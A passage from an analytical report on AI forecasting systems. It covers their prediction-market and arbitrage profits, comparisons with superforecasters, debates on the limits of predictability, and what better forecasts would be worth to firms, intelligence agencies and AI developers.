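The evidence for FutureSearch's portfolio is weaker. If luck typically moves such a portfolio's lead over the market by 20 percentage points a year, about one in ten portfolios with no skill would be at least 25 points ahead after a year. Astral Codex Ten does not report how long FutureSearch's portfolio had been running.

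Most traders do much worse. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money.

### Why the money runs out

Astral Codex Ten asked Preseen's founder whether his AI could grow its money by the same multiple over another seven months. He said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. Rivals with similar AIs were also starting to compete for what was left.

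The arithmetic supports him, since multiplying $2 million by 57,143 again would give $114 billion. Ordinary users had lost about half a billion dollars in Kalshi's whole history, according to Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). The first $2 million would have been only 0.4% of those losses, so its size doesn't rule out the original claim.

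Trading volume greatly overstates what a skilled trader can earn, because the trader profits only from the pricing error on each contract, and only until buying has moved the price. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's volume for the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion, of which some $68 billion involved parlays, which combine several predictions in one bet.

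This limit becomes tighter as an account grows. A trader with $35 can stake 5% of it on almost any market without affecting the price. For a trader with $1 million, 5% is $50,000, which would buy 100,000 contracts at 50 cents each. In the middling market from the break-even example, where 830 contracts move the price by one cent, the price would reach a dollar long before the trader had bought that many.

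A large account therefore has to grow by finding more mispriced markets instead of making bigger bets. In that example, a ten-point gap earned $417 before research costs, so making $2 million would take about 4,800 such gaps, or nearly 160 a week for seven months. A human trader could not research that many, but Astral Codex Ten says AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The AI's advantage may have come more from covering many questions than from unusual accuracy on any one of them.

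### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Some traders make money without forecasting anything, by finding prices that contradict each other. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. About $29 million came from sets of outcomes whose prices did not add up to a dollar, and $10.6 million from "yes" and "no" contracts on the same outcome. The most successful account made $2.01 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 each, and traded so often that it was probably a bot.

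Gebele and colleagues applied stricter rules to the same period and found $291,424, less than 1% as much. They counted a trade as arbitrage only if the trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and converted them within about ten seconds. Saguillo and colleagues allowed about an hour and counted sets that left out unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues also excluded "yes" and "no" pairs, because Polymarket treats an order for one as the mirror image of an order for the other.

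Prices can move between the first purchase and the last, so a trader who buys one half of a pair and then waits an hour to buy the other is making a bet. Much of the $39.6 million was therefore probably a reward for taking risks, so the lower figure is closer to what traders earned from simple price contradictions.

Many of the remaining gaps are tiny. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked prices for 173 basketball games in early 2026, looking for contradictions between bets on which team would win and bets on the margin. For example, one contract might pay a dollar if the favourite wins, and another might pay a dollar if the favourite does not win by two points or more. At least one of them must pay, so a trader who can buy both for a total of 99 cents is certain to profit.

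They found 290 such gaps. A trader who put up to $100 into each one would have made $559.59 in total, less than $2 per gap. In 77% of cases, less than $100 of contracts was available at the quoted prices. The "yes" and "no" prices of a single contract contradicted each other only seven times in the month.

### How fast prices react

The basketball gaps appeared mostly in the last minutes of games, when one basket can change the odds sharply. Half of them closed within 16 seconds. The seven gaps within single contracts lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. But the researchers checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they could not measure shorter gaps and must have missed many.

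A language model is too slow and too expensive to trade on these brief price gaps. A model that checks the market every half hour, like those in Prediction Arena, would catch a 16-second gap about once in 110 times. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and cost $8 to answer one question for Astral Codex Ten. The typical basketball gap would have closed in that time, and the $8 would have been four times the average profit. An ordinary program that compares prices can find the gaps in a fraction of a second for almost nothing.

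Speed does not guarantee a profit either. During games, the typical spread rose from about 4% to about 10% of the price, probably because traders who post offers fear dealing with someone who saw the latest score before they did.

Other gaps last much longer. The table combines these results with those from the stock-market studies.

| Mispricing | How long it lasted | What a trader needed |
|---|---|---|
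| "Yes" and "no" prices for one NBA contract | About four seconds | A fast program |
| Prices of related NBA contracts | About 16 seconds | A fast program that knows how the contracts are related |
| Sets of outcomes on Polymarket | Over 50 minutes in 59% of cases | Usually, money to tie up until settlement |
| Share prices after company headlines, 2021 to 2024 | A day or two | A model that understands the news, and very low trading costs |
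| Baxter's share price after changes in its 2009 report | About two months | A comparison of two long documents |

Most of the Polymarket gaps that Gebele and colleagues observed lasted nearly the whole hour they were watching. Those that closed during that hour usually did so within seconds. The long gaps were not hard to find, but profiting from them usually meant tying up money until settlement.

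A program can read a final score or an inflation figure and trade at once, using rules its owner wrote in advance. Such rules are much harder to write for news that needs interpretation, like a court ruling or a vague statement by a minister, so a slower AI forecaster may still have time to act on it. GPT-4 had its largest advantage over GPT-3.5 on topics to which share prices responded slowly.

That window may be closing, at least for large companies. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the agents bought shares with good news, but by then the news no longer predicted returns. They earned just as much when the researchers removed the headlines. The researchers recommend a feed that delivers news within minutes, but this would help only if the model could also decide before other traders did.

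A language model can reason slowly to find a logical link between two markets, and an ordinary program can then watch both prices and trade within milliseconds. Saguillo and colleagues used a small language model to look for such links among 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election. It flagged 1,576 pairs, but only 13 offered possible arbitrage after automatic and manual checks. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs. Current models should make fewer mistakes.

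A forecaster can prepare for scheduled news in the same way, for example by working out in advance what each possible inflation figure would mean for a contract. The program then only has to read the figure when it is released. For unexpected news, the model still has to do this analysis after the event, and insiders may already have moved the price.

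## What the pattern of wins says about AI capabilities

An AI forecaster that beats a crowd may have reasoned better, or it may have done work that nobody else thought worth doing. An AI's lead has four plausible explanations, and each predicts wins on different questions.

| Explanation | Where the AI should lead | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper diligence | Thin markets, one-off questions, long data series | People catch up once they can read the AI's research |
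| Greater speed | The first minutes or hours after news | The lead disappears if the AI's forecast arrives a day late |
| Steadier averaging | Any subject, against individuals or small groups | A single run of the AI has no lead, or a larger human group removes it |
| Better judgement | Busy markets and slow questions, where everyone has the same evidence | The lead remains when both sides have equal evidence, time and averaging |

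Of the AI forecasters' possible strengths, diligence has the most evidence behind it. Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans to answer one Metaculus Cup question, according to de Neufville. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources in the five-minute forecast it made for Astral Codex Ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a correlation of 0.42 between the number of research services a bot used in fall 2025 and its tournament score. That would account for about 18% of the variation in scores, though careful developers may have added more services and also built better bots in other ways.

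Speed explains less of the pattern, because models in *TimeSeek* and Prophet Arena did best long before a market closed and fell behind near the end, when reading quickly should have helped most. Speed is a more plausible explanation for Preseen's win in Market Pulse, where bots could update their forecasts at any hour. Metaculus could test this by comparing bots with people only in the hours after the people had updated.

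Averaging forecasts helps, and 86% of the fall 2025 winners combined several. Averaging may explain why a bot beats most individuals, but it does little to explain a win over a busy market, because human crowds average too.

There is little evidence that AI forecasters have better judgement than the crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, since they often concern "novel, one-off events". Cassi's May entry has the best AI result on those questions, a lead over the market price that is probably partly luck. On Federal Reserve decisions, superforecasters beat the market, while the AI system stayed close to it. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung towards no further rate rises. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is one episode, chosen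 by the company whose forecasters did well, but speed and diligence don't easily explain their success, because everyone had seen the news.

### Cheap wins and hard wins

If an AI forecaster beats the price in a market too thinly traded to cover the cost of a human analyst, the win mainly shows that the AI's research is cheap, because a competent analyst might have reached the same answer if someone had paid for the work.

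In a busy market, traders with money at stake have already done the profitable research, so an AI forecaster that keeps beating the market price must have found something they missed. This is much better evidence of insight than beating a quiet market, but the forecaster could still be winning by correcting a known bias, such as political prices that are too close to 50%, or by reading a long document that traders had skipped. To show insight convincingly, it would have to beat prices already corrected for known biases, on many questions, using evidence that traders had also read.

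Price movements after the forecast can help separate the explanations. Suppose a new market opens at 50%, an AI forecasts 70%, and the price climbs to 70% over the next week without any news. The AI found early what traders found later, so it won through diligence or speed. If prices in such markets usually stay near 50% but the events still happen 70% of the time, the AI detected something that traders never did.

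It can be hard to tell whether an AI won through diligence or judgement. If de Neufville is right that people often use judgement to save time, an AI that does the full analysis could win on questions that seem to need judgement. That ability would still be important, but winning this way would not show that the AI understands politics better than an expert with the same analysis.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

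Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, however good the models become (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). They think that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that people are already close to that limit. The prediction is one test of the view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did.

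The prediction has held so far. The best AI systems have roughly tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench and with the Pros on Metaculus. But its wording makes it hard to refute, because it applies especially to teams of people with "simple automated tools". If the tool is an AI forecaster, the team can copy its answers and never fall far behind. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that the whole essay treats people and their AI as one unit, so that every improvement in AI counts as a gain for the people.

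Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, made a competing prediction that avoids this problem, giving a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI assistance by the end of November 2026. The prediction would also come true if AI beat superforecasters, or had a lower Brier score than platforms such as Metaculus or Polymarket on representative questions, but nobody has clearly shown either. The looser claim about most trained people has probably come true, since *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Both predictions could be right, because an AI can beat most trained individuals without beating a good team.

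Human performance can plateau for a long time below the limit of what is possible. *AI is not normal technology* points out that protein-structure prediction had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. However, a protein's structure already exists when someone predicts it, whereas an election may be decided by a scandal that has not happened yet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies more broadly that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. A much stronger model might find patterns in events that now look random, but it could not remove irreducible uncertainty.

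Two forecasters who are both close to the true probability must also be close to each other, so disagreement gives a rough check on their accuracy. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 market questions, the AIA Forecaster and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.045). At least one of them must therefore have typically been more than ten points from the true probability. The blend of the two also beat the market, so unless leakage explains the gain, the market was not as accurate as it could have been. Agreement doesn't show that forecasters are accurate, since they may all have read the same misleading article.

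### How much room is left?

Daniel Reeves thinks there is a low limit on how accurate forecasts can get, so he expects AI to become slightly better than the best people in the next couple of years, but not much better. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He also points to a 2010 study he co-wrote, which compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. He says the markets' advantage was very small.

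Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide. The markets reduced the typical error by 3% in sport and 6% for films, but leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In football, even knowing how good both teams were improved the forecasts by only twice as much as the market then did. The markets in the study beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points, whereas Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13 on their questions. This shows that world events are more predictable than sport, but not how much predictability the Pros have missed, because part of the 0.13 comes from easy questions.

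He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%, and makes three guesses at where it might stop improving. The guesses are on a Metaculus-based scale where the Pros score 35, the best AI forecaster scores 30 and perfect foresight scores 100. For each guess, he considers events that have a 50% chance according to a market of skilled forecasters, and estimates the average probability the AI would give to the ones that happen. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his estimates, assuming the AI is well calibrated and sorts the events into two equal groups.

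| Basis for the guess | AI's score | Average forecast when the event happens | Chances in the two groups | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves on people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.08 |
| AI improves on the leading team, Samotsvety, as much as that team improved on earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.12 |
| People are as far from the limit as they are in chess | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.24 |

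A rise from 50% to 54% is worth more than it sounds, because an AI that could sort 50-cent contracts this way would earn about 14 cents on each before costs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of 0.301 on toss-ups in *TimeSeek*, higher than even the chess-based guess. That older model had surely not passed the limits of forecasting, so the prices it beat were probably much worse than those in the skilled market Alexander imagines. Its large lead over such weak prices is therefore little evidence of where those limits are.

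The guesses are very rough. Alexander did approximate arithmetic with help from AI, and Samotsvety's lead is based on its own published record. A reviewer told him the team might score 40 rather than 50 in messier conditions.

He expected the evidence to be decisive within two years of July 2026. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, the best AI would rise from 30 to about 52 in that time, just past the higher estimate for Samotsvety. Reaching 56 would take about 29 months. Two years of steady progress would show that AI can pass the best human forecasters, but might not show whether it will go far beyond them.

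Alexander and Reeves also disagree about what a plateau would mean. Alexander treats forecasting as a test case for other skills. If AI stops near the human level, he thinks Kapoor and Narayanan may also be right that it won't become far more persuasive than people. Reeves expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception. He compares a plateau in forecasting to AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He is convincing that a plateau would be weak evidence about AI's other abilities, since the events themselves could be too unpredictable. But a large lead on busy markets would be hard to explain without superhuman judgement.

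Neither side has changed its position much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Forecasting falls between the two because its answers are easy to check but may take months to arrive. In the same month, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, then discussed the kinds of question on which nobody has yet shown this.

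### What experts thought a win would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others when AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. In the results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

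In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment objects that many of those who predicted an early win also thought it would mean little. They reasoned that the human score was fixed, many questions were about data, and new AI entries arrived every two weeks, so one would eventually beat the score by chance. One superforecaster disagreed and expected the last improvement to be "brutally hard for AI", because it would require excellent calibration on many odd questions.

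Good Judgment is right that an early date need not mean a high opinion of AI. But these objections are mostly about the benchmark, and they would be much weaker if AI beat people who answered the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited the leading AI labs to such a contest and has had no response.

Many respondents expected AI to struggle with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and its reference classes (sets of comparable past cases) are hard to find. The first problem matters less for language models because they can read speeches and treaties directly, but the second remains. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment says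 machines are "backward looking by definition" when conditions are changing. People also have only the past to learn from, so the useful comparison is how well each adapts old cases to a new situation. Existing benchmarks don't measure that separately.

### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the systems did not seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expected results from a new test within a few months.

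Conditional questions are slow to score because many of the conditions never come true. If each condition has a 10% chance, researchers need an average of ten questions for every one they can score. If they compare forecasts for a Democratic win and a Democratic loss, they can score only one of the two.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and the winner has no effect on the economy.

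| | Weak economy | Strong economy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a recession next year, whoever wins | 50% | 10% |

The chance of a recession is 37% if the Democrats win and 20% if they lose. Both numbers are right, but the Democrats win more often when the economy is already weak, and a weak economy makes a recession more likely. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure the effect of electing Democrats.

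Forecasting each column separately solves the problem, because the winner makes no difference within either column. With ten yes-or-no background facts instead of one, there are 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI, and Alexander says at least one company already tries something similar. The method works only if the list includes everything that affects both the election and the economy. Leaving out an important fact would bias the answer, and more forecasts would not correct it. AI's low cost helps with the number of forecasts, but choosing the right facts takes judgement.

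The institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe what happens with and without the change. If the decision shifts a roughly 50% chance of winning by ten points, about 200 replays of each version would make the difference twice its standard error. Although a game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than a real economy, the test could still show how much accuracy an AI loses as it moves from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Alexander sees no obvious reason for that loss to differ in the real world.

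### Events far in the future

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Their track records, like those of AI forecasters, come from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

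Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for a track record. On an Astral Codex Ten question about whether the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance, Preseen's estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The AI systems may share errors because they use similar models and sources. Outcomes would also do little to show which system was better. If 7% were exactly right, it would take about 3,200 independent questions of this kind for its lead in accuracy over 8.8% to exceed two standard errors.

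Thorough research, which AI can do with little effort, should also help less with long-range forecasts. A search can find every vaccine trial now under way but not a discovery that scientists will make in 2035. Long-range forecasts depend more on choosing the right comparison and deciding how far a trend will continue, so proof that AI forecasters beat the crowd on them would be good evidence of judgement.

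Alexander's reaction shows how little authority AI forecasters have on such questions. He asked about a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously challenged his views.

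### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress has surprised both human and AI forecasters. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' seven Millennium Problems that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Metaculus forecasters had also given only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

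AI forecasting advanced faster than many expected. In a podcast that Bastani and colleagues recall, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which was much closer.

A few famous misses can make forecasts look worse than they are. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and people remember that one better than the 19 times nothing happened. The misses are also related, because one mistake about the pace of progress would affect dozens of forecasts. An earlier survey, in which 352 AI scientists gave dates for 32 milestones, did better. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

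One plausible reason for the underestimates is that good forecasters have learned to expect less change than people usually predict. That habit improved many forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, but it fails when a field is changing quickly. AI forecasters have a further handicap because most of the text they learned from describes older, weaker models, which search can only partly correct.

Astral Codex Ten says that AI specialists have predicted AI's course better than superforecasters. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits their success to taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that became agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects politics and economics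 to matter more to AI's future from now on, so extending trend lines will no longer be enough. An AI forecaster that only extends trend lines could therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well but predict governments' responses to them badly.

### Does forecasting improve with general ability?

Karger and colleagues observed in 2024 that models with superhuman scores on many other benchmarks still trailed expert forecasters. Newer models have since improved steadily in Metaculus's tests, which shows that general improvements carry over to forecasting. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

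The link is weaker when models can't look anything up. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, newer Claude models did no better than older ones when neither could search. Vaticinus Research found that newer models added no more to ForecastBench's market prices than older ones did. These results suggest that newer models have improved more at finding and using evidence than at judging evidence that traders already have. That again supports diligence as the main explanation.

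The rise in forecasting accuracy over time also exaggerates its link with skill in mathematics or coding. Newer models are usually trained on more recent news, which improves their forecasts even if they reason no better. A fairer test would give models with the same training cutoff the same search results, then check whether those with higher scores in mathematics or coding forecast more accurately.

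Forecasting still lags behind those fields. The mathematician working with Claude announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within months of a tournament in which the best bots only tied with ten Pros. The gap could reflect a limit on how accurate any forecast can be, but slow feedback would also explain it. A computer can check many mathematical proofs in minutes, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, while a forecast made today may take months to score. Developers can get faster feedback by training on past events, but only if the model hasn't already learned the outcomes.

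## What better forecasts would be worth to a state, a firm or an AI developer

A forecast has practical value only if it changes what someone does. It gives a state or company an advantage over rivals only if it is also better than public forecasts and the rivals cannot get it.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million to protect a factory against an event that would otherwise cost it $50 million. Protection pays if the chance of the event is above 20%. The public forecast is 15%, so the company does nothing and has an expected loss of $7.5 million. Now suppose the company faces many such risks, all with a public forecast of 15%, and its own forecaster can sort them into two equal groups with chances of 5% and 25%. The company leaves the safer group unprotected, with an expected loss of $2.5 million per risk, and spends $10 million on each of the others. Its average cost falls to $6.25 million,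 a saving of $1.25 million per risk.

The saving depends on how well the forecaster can separate the risks.

| Chances in the two groups | Improvement in expected Brier score | Average saving per risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 18% | 0.0009 | None |
| 10% and 20% | 0.0025 | None |
| 5% and 25% | 0.0100 | $1.25 million |
| 0% and 30% | 0.0225 | $2.5 million |
| 0% and 100% (perfect foresight) | 0.1275 | $6 million |

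Better accuracy is worth nothing here unless it identifies a group of risks with a chance above 20%. If the public forecast had been 19%, even separating the risks into groups at 17% and 21% would have saved $250,000 per risk. Slightly better forecasts are therefore most useful when the decision is close.

If the company trusts a bad forecaster and the chance is really 15% in both groups, it protects half its factories for no good reason, and its average cost rises to $8.75 million. To check the forecaster, it would need about 47 resolved cases before the expected gap between the 5% and 25% groups exceeded two standard errors. A company with hundreds of suppliers could collect that many in a year, but a ministry worried about an invasion could not.

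The example also assumes that protection always works. If it prevents the loss only half the time, it is worth its cost only when the chance of loss without it is above 40%, so a correct forecast of 25% no longer justifies it. A decision-maker therefore also needs to know how much an action would change the outcome, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters have been weaker on such conditional questions.

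The company in this example saves the same amount even if its competitors have the same forecast. Competitors' forecasts matter when one side gains at another's expense, such as when two AI developers want the last available computing capacity.

Beating the public forecast is difficult where good forecasters have already worked on the question. In Wilson's summer results, the best bots only tied with the Pros. It should be much easier to improve on what a firm already has for its private questions, such as whether a supplier will miss a deadline, because these usually have no public forecast. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) mentions Google and Twitch as companies that have used forecasting techniques on matters such as internal projects.

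### The intelligence tournaments

The closest precedent is the forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won it. The project's best method for combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, according to Tetlock and colleagues, and beat a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%.

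Over the same period, the agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. The two projects shared some questions, so researchers could compare volunteers using public sources with officials who had access to secrets.

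On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market, according to a study by an IARPA official. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, summarise the study. The method pooled superforecasters with many ordinary volunteers, so the study did not test whether superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30%, though people often cite the figure as proof that they do. Nobody has data comparing superforecasters alone with the classified market.

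The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result away from 50%, while the officials' forecast was a market price. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the volunteers did about as well as the officials when they used a market too. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the officials' market. So most of the 34.7% probably came from better ways of combining forecasts, which any agency could have copied.

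It is still striking that volunteers without security clearance could match officials who had it. But the officials chose which questions to answer, and many may have answered questions outside their field. A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues gives the example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the rouble.

The evidence on ordinary intelligence reports is weaker still. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and put the same questions to the classified market. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were closer to the outcomes than these estimates by 0.114.

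Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and found that those five analysts' forecasts explained much of the result.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Analysts' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Analysts' first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Analysts' own forecasts, after reading the report | 0.150 |

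Working alone, the five analysts matched the market. Those who forecast badly also produced bad scores for the reports, so the study partly measured their own skill. The analysts' forecasts improved after they read the reports, which suggests the reports contained useful information, though they may also have used later news. The analysts' final lead over the market was not quite statistically significant.

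### Why the agencies hardly changed

Even with these doubts, the forecasts seem accurate enough to have been useful to analysts, but one official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the classified market. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which said running a permanent service was outside its research mandate. Funding ended in 2020. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts made with its method into finished reports.

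Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Sixty per cent described bureaucratic obstacles, such as no office being responsible for the forecasts, or managers who feared a record of their mistakes. Fifty-six per cent said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. "I truly did not know it was valuable at all," one analyst said. Many interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have been too quick to blame institutions rather than the tools.

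Some of the lack of interest was reasonable. One interviewee said most major foreign-policy choices do not depend on whether an event's chance is 20% or 40%. In the factory example, this would mean both numbers fall on the same side of the threshold.

One complaint about the market was that it gave a number without reasons. AI forecasters would remove that complaint because they can write out their reasoning and cite sources. But only 8% of the interviewees blamed a lack of transparency. Better algorithms would not have helped much either. Martin tested several statistical models on the Good Judgment Project's data, and none beat a weighted and recalibrated average of the forecasts. Most interviewees thought the market had needed a senior official who demanded to see its forecasts.

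Governments still use crowd forecasting. Martin lists Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which advises the US government, as continuing projects.

### Who uses AI forecasters now

Investment firms provide the clearest documented use. Bridgewater says in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems "now manage billions of dollars" and earn returns above the market. Fortune (2024) reported on the opening of the $2 billion machine-learning fund behind this effort. Bridgewater does not say how much of the trading relies on the AIA Forecaster rather than its other models, and outsiders can't check the returns. It also warns in its risk statement that errors in the AI's output could be material.

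Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) lists DRW, a trading firm, among the investors in the $4 million first funding round of Mantic, a forecasting company. The investment suggests that DRW is interested in Mantic's forecasts, but doesn't show that it trades on them.

Cassi, which had one of the best results on ForecastBench, wants to sell to governments. Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it on a £500,000 funding round, says Cassi's forecasts support "boards and commanders" but names no client. Cassi's chief executive is a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer who advised the British prime minister on technology and defence, according to *Keith Dear*, a speaker profile from the defence trade fair DSEI.

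Defence ministries are paying for related tools. *Britain set to award AI military decision support contract* (UK Defence Journal, June 2026) describes Project Strong, a prototype that will combine intelligence and propose courses of action, though the published description does not mention probability forecasts. Janes, a defence information company, has announced that it will combine its military data with "AI-driven forecasting" from another firm, Seerist, for defence and intelligence customers. Étienne Voutaz, author of *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (2026), works for the Swiss defence department on machine-learning methods for detecting early signs of riots, wars and revolutions. None of these announcements describes a decision that an AI forecast changed.

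AI developers can clearly build good forecasters, since xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems in ForecastBench, but that doesn't show that they use them to plan their own business. According to Astral Codex Ten, DeepMind once used human superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models.

### How an advantage could grow

The case for a lasting lead rests mostly on argument. The best-supported part is that AI could forecast many decisions too small to justify hiring a human team. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per question, while FutureSearch's system costs $8 and takes five minutes. Suppose a company faces decisions 1,000 times smaller than the factory one, where $10,000 buys protection against a $50,000 loss. A forecaster who can separate the 5% risks from the 25% risks saves $1,250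 per decision, which covers the $8 but not a human team. With 1,000 such decisions a year, the company would save as much as it did on one factory. The forecasting costs are real, but the example assumes that AI can separate a firm's everyday risks that well.

Speed would help when acting early costs less than acting late. A firm that foresees a port closure two weeks before its competitors can book other ships before prices rise. But if the firm's board has to approve the booking and meets only once a month, a forecast that takes five minutes may be no more useful than one that takes three weeks.

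Private data could make an advantage harder to copy. Bridgewater calls its databases and decades of written market reasoning "irreplaceable". The company Lightning Rod claims in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that its small forecasting model runs on a single graphics chip and that customers can run it on their own systems. An intelligence agency could then give the model secret reports without revealing the reports or the agency's questions to an outside company. It is unknown whether secret information would improve an AI's forecasts much. The analysts in Mandel's study did better after reading classified reports, but the volunteers matched the officials without reading any.

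An AI developer could also keep its best model for its own use. At the recent rate of improvement, 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, a six-month lead would be worth about five points, enough to raise the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 74%. This would rarely change one big decision, but the gains could add up over thousands of small ones. The lead would be larger if the company's models were improving faster than the public trend, and smaller if forecasts were already nearly as accurate as irreducible uncertainty allows.

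Developers that sell forecasts might also learn from their customers' questions. If a ministry asks every morning about a blockade of a particular strait, whoever runs the system can guess what the ministry is worried about. This is a possibility rather than a documented practice, but it gives governments a reason to want their own systems. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is similarly uneasy about the world's most powerful companies controlling accurate forecasting systems.

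### How an advantage could disappear

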